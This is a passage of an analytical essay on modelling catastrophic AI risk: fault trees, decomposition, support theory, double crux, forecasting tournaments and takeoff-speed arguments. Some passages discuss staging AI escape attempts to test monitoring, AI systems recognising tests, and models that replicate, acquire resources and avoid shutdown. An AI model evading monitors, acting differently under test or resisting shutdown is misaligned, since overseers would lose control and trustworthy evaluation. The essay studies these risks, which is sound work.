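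*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a later, quantified MTAIR model. It uses Carlsmith's premises and his reviewers' estimates, and lets users give some weight to broader considerations such as comparisons with past technologies. It therefore mostly returns to a single route, while the models with many routes have no probabilities. Quantifying a model with many routes would require experts to estimate dozens of conditional probabilities, many about events they have hardly thought about.

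Uncertainty about the inputs to the quantified model can also mislead people. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of two premises has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and can't choose between the two figures. The product could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Its mean is 25%, the same as if she had put each premise at 50%, but its median is 9%. As the MTAIR team added uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. Anyone who reports the median can therefore make the risk look smaller just by admitting more doubt. If survival requires several conditions instead, the same doubt makes the median risk look larger.

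The mean is the better guide for decisions, but it has its own hidden premise, that the doubts are independent. If the forecaster's two premises are equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the mean product is 41%, compared with 25% if the doubts were independent. The MTAIR model treats the doubts as independent. They probably aren't, because someone who has underestimated one danger from AI may well have underestimated others.

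More recent work has concentrated on describing the routes to catastrophe more completely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and trace how misalignment, misuse, careless organisations and competition could lead to each. They also include people's failure to recover afterwards, a step that Carlsmith's chain leaves implicit. A disaster can be enormous without being permanent, so an argument for existential catastrophe needs a premise about recovery as well as one about damage. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

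*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still hard to use for decisions such as which safeguards to fund or where to set a limit on acceptable risk. These decisions usually need at least rough numbers. A diagram without them can't show whether blocking one route to catastrophe would remove most of the risk or almost none.

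### What people miss when a branch is missing

Barrett and Baum sensibly put a box labelled "other" on many branches of their tree, but people are bad at judging what belongs in such a box. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six branches for specific problems, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version with three of the six specific branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

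If the students with pruned trees had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those failures into "other". Slovic and colleagues report how much they moved, along with results for professional mechanics:

| Group (full tree / pruned tree) | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Share of the missing failures moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree (93 / 29) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
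| Students, second pruned tree (93 / 26) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree (13 / 16) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures on a tree where students moved 16%, though the groups of mechanics were very small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still adjusted too little.

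The figures for what "other" should have been come from people who saw the full tree, not from records of actual breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of branches changes people's answers, but not which answers were closest to the truth. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. Someone who sees a diagram with only one route to an AI catastrophe may likewise underestimate the total risk.

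Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description gets a certain amount of support from the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support. This accounts for the unpacking effect, because a list of a hypothesis's parts usually increases its support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked and making others more vivid.

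Suppose that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 in someone's mind and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has 9, so she gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She then reads one of two lists, neither of which contains any facts about AI that are new to her. If a list of routes to catastrophe doubles the support for catastrophe to 2, her estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If a list of ways that things could go well doubles the support for the alternative to 18, her estimate falls to 1/19, or 5%.

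Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. They help explain why believers tend to list ways to fail and sceptics tend to list safeguards, and why each list seems persuasive. Some of the increase may be a correction, since people do forget routes. But a person can also make a hypothesis seem more likely just by splitting it into smaller parts. If someone never assigns a route less than 1%, 100 independent routes will give a total probability of at least 63%, however far-fetched the routes are.

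The theory isn't fully right. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. So it is worth asking one group for the chance of catastrophe and another for the chance of avoiding it, after showing both groups equally detailed lists of the ways each could happen. If the answers don't add up to about 100%, the wording is probably influencing them.

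### Does decomposition make estimates more accurate?

The best evidence for decomposition comes from quantities that researchers can look up. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected that multiplying component estimates would help only when the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it. In their reanalysis of two published studies, decomposition improved accuracy on all nine problems that fitted this description, but not on the six that didn't. In their new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on 10 problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse.

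This makes sense if people know the parts better than the whole. Hardly anyone knows roughly how many cups of coffee a country drinks in a year, but many people can guess its population and a typical person's coffee consumption reasonably well. When people already have a reasonable idea of the whole, splitting it up only adds chances to make a mistake.

Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, compared direct and decomposed estimates of uncertain quantities. They asked people for full probability distributions, which show how likely each possible value is. Even for these quantities, decomposition did little to improve accuracy or calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matched how often they were right.

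*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Suppose each of six figures is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If all six figures are too high, or all too low, as might happen if one background belief influences every figure, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 11.

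The results for Bayesian networks look much better, although the tasks were different. BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi) is an online system that trains small groups to build a network together and write a report from it. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Kevin Korb, Erik Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 people to one of 25 BARD teams of six to nine members or to work alone with ordinary office software. The teams did better than the 58 individuals on all three probability problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

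These are huge effects, but the teams had training, software and one another's help as well as the networks. An earlier experiment, in which people worked alone with BARD's network tools, found a smaller but still large benefit of about 0.8 standard deviations. So the networks probably help by themselves, though it is unclear how much they contributed to the later result.

### Estimating something that has never happened

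The BARD problems gave people the information they needed and had answers that the researchers could calculate. The results show that networks help people get from a set of probabilities to the right conclusion, which is useful for checking whether someone's estimate of AI risk follows from her other beliefs. Most of the disagreement about AI is about the probabilities themselves, and the results don't show that networks help people find the right ones.

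MacGregor and Armstrong's result applies to AI risk only to the extent that people know the parts better than the whole. They may know more about whether companies will have strong incentives to build capable agents than about the total risk. It is much less clear that they know more about whether AI systems will seek power once they can keep it. Splitting the risk into six probabilities that are each as uncertain as the total may clarify a disagreement without making anyone's estimate more accurate.

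The experiments on missing branches probably apply better to AI catastrophe. Mechanics diagnose car failures every working day, yet they overlooked more than half of what was missing from the trees. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so people who draw trees of them have probably left out more than they think. An expert who assigns 2% to "other" should at least ask what she would have assigned it before somebody thought of the last route on the list.

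Formal models can also make people too confident. Slovic and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a multimillion-dollar American analysis of the chance of a nuclear meltdown. A later review committee praised its advances but was "certain that the error bands are understated". In another case, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, and none of the ranges did. Both groups of experts were working on subjects that people had studied for a long time.

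A company can measure some branches of an AI tree directly. It can have a model or a person stage escape attempts to find out how often its monitoring misses them, and it can hire people to try to steal its models. Replacing guesses with results like these is a good reason to decompose the risk, even if the total remains very uncertain. Using these results still relies on the premise that staged attempts resemble real ones, which becomes weaker as systems get better at recognising tests.

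## Finding the premises that divide experts

A crux is a claim that, once settled, would change a person's view of the conclusion. Testing a company's monitoring with staged escape attempts will do little to resolve a disagreement between a believer and a sceptic unless both have said which result would change their minds. The figures from Carlsmith's reviewers show which premises two people disagree about, but not what evidence would bring them closer together.

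An argument can need a premise that isn't a crux for the person making it. Suppose someone expects a catastrophe because AI systems will be misaligned, and also because people will delegate too much to them. Her first argument needs the premise about misalignment, but that premise isn't a crux for her if she would still expect a catastrophe after giving it up.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a way to find cruxes in conversation. Sabien, one of its instructors, described it in *Double Crux* (2017). Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about the first. LessWrong's *Double Crux*, a short guide on the forum of that name, gives the example of two people arguing about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks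 there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't, and either would switch sides if proved wrong about the crocodiles.

The aim is for both people to accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts. Two people arguing about school uniforms might agree that schools should have them if they prevent bullying, and not otherwise. They can then look for evidence on whether uniforms prevent bullying.

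Instructors have said that they always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took more than five hours. This is weak evidence because they teach the method. A reader of Sabien's post suspected that the method works mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win, rather than because they find a crux. Testing this would require comparing pairs who look for cruxes with pairs who have a friendly discussion of the same length without looking for them.

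### Putting numbers on a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has developed a version that uses probabilities. Each person estimates how likely some near-term event is, and says what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened and if it didn't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Ana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%. They consider whether an independent evaluator will find by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

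| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of the finding | 40% | 10% | |
| Risk if it happens | 32% | 5.5% | 26.5 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 12% | 0.5% | 11.5 points |

Each person's two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely that person thinks the finding is, must average back to the starting figure:

- Ana: 0.40 × 32% + 0.60 × 12% = 20%
- Ben: 0.10 × 5.5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1%

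If the averages didn't match, at least one of the figures would have to change.

The expected gap afterwards depends on whose probability for the finding we use. It is 17.5 points with Ana's 40% and 13 with Ben's 10%. The Institute compromises by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives the finding a 21% chance. The expected gap is then 14.7 points, so learning whether the finding occurs would remove a little under a quarter of the disagreement on average. But if the finding did occur, the gap would grow to 26.5 points.

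Ana and Ben each expect the other's estimate to move toward their own, which they expect to stay the same on average. Ana expects her estimate to average 20% and Ben's to rise to an average of 2.5%, while Ben expects his to average 1% and Ana's to fall to an average of 14%. If they had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap could not have shrunk, whatever their other figures. This is a good reason for double crux to require a second claim that the two people also disagree about.

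The Institute also calculates an event's value of information, which measures how much one person expects to learn from it. If someone's estimate of the risk moves from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing it by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen gives a percentage. The evaluator's finding scores 5.9% for Ana and 11.4% for Ben.

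### The tournament and the adversarial collaboration

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity, worked together, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

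Some participants in the tournament doubted that they had argued the question properly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes Damien Laird, who wrote that "team engagement seemed to fall off over the course of the tournament". Another participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped.

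To test whether better engagement would help, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, debated online and had about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

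Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so this small convergence was partly a response to the news.

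Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement, because in a survey at the end, each group's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched the other group's own. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not be typical of people with more moderate views.

### The best short-run cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. The table shows some of the results. The deadline for every event is 2030, except the one about growth, where it is 2070. Each figure is a separate median, so the estimates in a row needn't average back to the starting figures.

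| Event | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% less |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% less |
| Computing power needed for top results on a major benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.4% less |
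| AI solves one of a list of famous maths problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 1.6% more |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.1% | 5.3% more |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 10.3% more |

The evaluator's finding was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic "Blake" put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned "Yael" put it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% with the finding and fall to 19.4% without it, while Blake's would stay close to 0.2% either way. The expected gap between them shrinks by only about one percentage point, nearly all of it because Yael would worry less if there were no such finding by 2030.

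Some popular topics were not cruxes. In both groups, the median person's estimate of the risk would not change if the American economy grew 4% a year, or if a law required AI systems to be tested before release. People who argue about AI's near-term economic effects may therefore be arguing about something that does not affect either side's estimate of catastrophic risk.

### The longer run

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to at least one of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

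The two groups disagreed about when such outcomes might happen. The concerned group gave them a 35% chance before 2100, and the sceptics gave them 7.6%. For the period from 2200 to 3023, the concerned group gave 1% and the sceptics gave 20%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. So a sceptic who says "AI won't cause a catastrophe" may only mean that it won't cause one this century.

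The other main disagreements were about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements are mostly over claims about causes and the future, the same kinds of premise that Koçak and colleagues found divided Lex Fridman's guests.

Some sceptics who gave low estimates were still concerned. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. For at least these two, the size of the estimate was not a crux in deciding what to do.

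### Which cruxes have events settled?

Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but the one about mathematics has been answered. Its list included the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved it, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several computer proof-checkers. OpenAI had already released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

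Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The 2023 participants' estimates implied that it was not. Neither group's median estimate would change much if AI solved such a problem, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower than if AI didn't. However, those estimates were ten-minute guesses, and the proof came years before the deadline. It would be easy to ask the same 22 people again.

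Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can also now be checked. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a follow-up that year showing that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred. This should make sceptics doubt late dates such as 2450, but it matters less for premises about AI's goals or about how hard it is to kill everyone.

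The evaluator question is harder to judge. In 2026 AI agents got onto the internet and acquired resources, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things in realistic conditions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the wording doesn't make clear how difficult this has to be. It might be enough for copies of a model to restart one another when somebody shuts one down, or the model might have to break into secured private computing clusters. Two people who haven't agreed on which of these counts could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it settles their crux.

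### Combining several cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each event separately, so their results can't show how people would react to several surprises together. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts for simplified Bayesian networks made of forecasting questions. In these trees, the most useful second question can depend on the answer to the first. For example, if an evaluator finds that models can copy themselves, the next question might be whether governments respond.

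The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on a public forecasting site, lets anyone forecast this outcome given each of the study's four most informative indicators. But it pairs the indicators with the outcome one at a time, which loses the main advantage of a tree.

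### Why settling a crux may not bring agreement

People who start with different estimates of the risk can agree about the evidence and still move further apart. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by ten, so someone at 20% should move to 71% and someone at 0.1% should move to 1%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, although neither has made a mistake. The person at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to move far, because she can give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise her estimate to 1% or more.

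Many people's views also rest on a lot of small considerations. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked out the most informative question for each participant, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. The crux in the invented example of Ana and Ben scores about the same, but it removes far more of their disagreement because it matters to both of them. In the study, the questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other.

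Part of the disagreement was about whom to trust. For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. They already found the researchers' reasoning unconvincing, so they saw no reason to follow it if its conclusions changed.

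Sometimes people disagree about which way the same evidence points. Ten participants thought that economic growth above 15% in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. Each reading is an unstated premise, and debating whether the growth will happen doesn't test either one.

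People are also poor at predicting what will change their minds. Most concerned participants didn't expect new AI policies to affect their estimates much, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. Participants also considered two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate.

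Some of the deepest disagreements were about questions outside AI, such as who has the burden of proof, which no event before 2030 will settle. The sceptics thought catastrophe would require many things to go wrong, while the concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes a related premise among machine learning researchers, that things will go well by default and nobody needs to change anything without overwhelming evidence to the contrary.

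For disagreements like these, exchanging whole models may help more than searching for a single crux. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of the problem and filling in your own probabilities. A sceptic could do this with the concerned group's list of things that must go right, and a concerned person with the sceptics' list of things that must go wrong. If the result is far from someone's direct estimate, either that estimate is wrong or the borrowed model leaves out something she believes, which she can try to write down.

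## Unstated premises in arguments about takeoff speed

In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was centuries later than the concerned group's. Part of that gap probably comes from different views of takeoff speed. The argument for a fast takeoff is often a single sentence, "AI will automate AI research, so progress will explode", and so is the argument for a slow one, "Technology has always diffused slowly, so AI will too." Both leave out most of the premises they need.

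### The feedback argument

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates progress by improving its own software while hardware stays fixed. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

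Here is the one-line argument with its gaps filled. The unstated claims are in square brackets.

- C: AI progress will accelerate until years of advances take months or less.
  - F1: AI systems will be able to do all the work of AI research.
  - F2: [Companies will use these systems to build better ones, which will build better ones in turn.]
  - F3: [Each improvement will increase automated research effort by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.]
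  - F4: [There will be enough computing power, or compute, for the experiments.]
  - F5: [No task that only people can do will hold up the rest for long.]
  - F6: [No step in the cycle will take a fixed amount of time.]
  - F7: [F3 will stay true for long enough to matter.]

I. J. Good's 1965 version states more of this than the one-liner does. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and noted that designing machines is one such activity. That gives him F1 and, for intellectual work, F5. He also said that the machine could design better machines, but he left it implicit that the process could repeat, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good didn't state F3, F4, F6 or F7, yet he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

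Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the subject on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky made F3 explicit by arguing that self-improvement would either peter out or run away, because anything in between would require returns in a narrow range. Hanson expected improvements to come from many sources and to spread between competitors. Much of the debate was therefore about a different premise, that the gains stay with whoever makes them. An argument for a takeover by a single system depends on that premise, but one for an explosion doesn't. The debate largely left F4 and F6 unstated. Compute for experiments and long training runs seem less important if one pictures a program rewriting its own code.

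### When progress accelerates

F3 has a precise form. Let S be the quality of a company's AI software and L the amount of research labour. A standard equation from the economics of innovation, written here for the growth rate of S, is

growth rate of S = k × L^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the rate of progress from the same labour. The constant k sets the overall pace.

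While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same hardware, so L is proportional to S. Writing L = cS and substituting gives

growth rate of S = k × c^λ × S^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with S only if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

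Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 21 months | 6 months | 8 days |
| All ten doublings | 10 years | 5 years | 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Even if r is 0.8, this takes only a decade, so a sceptic who shows that r is below 1 has ruled out an explosion but not a very large change. If r is 1.5, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in the first 20.5 months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

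Two people can agree on r and still expect very different takeoffs, because r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ − β determines how sharply. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but the ten doublings take 45 months instead of 20.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues report estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. Across the areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, at which point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

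A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord describes λ as at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Reducing λ to 1 and keeping r the same would stretch the tenfold acceleration from about 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, but the difference of about six months comes from a number that people rarely mention.

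The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their compute. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from the extra compute, which would not keep growing in a software intelligence explosion. r falls by whatever share of the credit compute deserves, so an estimate of 1.2 drops below 1 if that share is more than a sixth, and an estimate of 1.9 does if it is more than about 47%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but also give reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a few brilliant automated researchers might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

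The measure of labour is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish papers in a field. The estimates also measure how much less compute it takes to *train* a model to a given standard, while the step from S to L in the derivation depends on how much compute it takes to *run* one. Using the estimates for that step relies on the unstated premise that the two are interchangeable.

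### Efficiency and capability

Arguments that use a single number for software quality also rest on the unstated premise that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He replaces the single number with capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

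In his model, an explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks without gaining any automated researchers.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its continuous growth rate of 92% a year by growth in research staff of 86% a year, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. He estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives returns of 3.45. When he varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations.

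Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. But the data on efficiency are poor. Estimates of its growth from his four sources range from 9% to 117% a year. Using only the lowest or only the highest estimate would give returns of about 0.1 or 1.4, so the answer can depend on which source is used.

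The model also shows that F1 is stronger than the argument needs. In it, AI never does all the research, yet progress can still explode if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. METR similarly criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Showing that people will always do some of the research would therefore refute F1 but not the repaired argument.

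### Compute, human tasks and delays

Tadepalli's model covers the compute that runs automated researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. An analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

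Data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have reduced their dependence on this text by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this approach because an agent can make a change and quickly measure the result. Biology often suits it less because laboratory results are slower and noisier.

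"Progress" may therefore change meaning between the premises and the conclusion. The equation is about software efficiency, while the conclusion is usually about intelligence in general. Ord points out that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that is good at work no algorithm can score. An explosion in efficiency could leave AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others.

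Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose such tasks take up 10% of the time in a research project, and AI makes the other 90% instantaneous. The project then goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI can speed it up unless the human share shrinks. If that share falls to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and co-authors that sufficiently fast automation could trigger an explosion despite such tasks, but the result assumes that AI improves hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

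They also found no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps could slow progress. The most important of these steps is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. Ord analyzes such delays mathematically using what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He illustrates it with a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

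If no doubling can take less than three months, growth settles at four doublings a year, a 16-fold annual improvement that is extremely fast but far from infinite. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time approaches zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. He also shows that growth can keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each round brings a larger improvement. F6 is therefore needed for a mathematical singularity but not for an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. The argument for an explosion needs only the weaker premise that the unavoidable delays are short compared with the improvements they bring.

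F7 comes last in the list, but it is important because how much progress speeds up depends on how long returns hold up. In the earlier example, r starts at 1.5. If it falls below 1 after three doublings, the software is by then 8 times better and progress is about 2.8 times as fast as at the start. If returns hold up for ten doublings, the software is about 1,000 times better and progress is 32 times as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Ord lists several limits that could come sooner, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. He also shows that, outside the simplest models, nobody can tell from a finite stretch of data whether growth will explode.

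### What automated research has done so far

The evidence that AI is taking over research work is much better than it was a year ago. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, from research. The 26% figure is more useful than the 80% because a company could automate nearly all of its coding while people still chose what to try.

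METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

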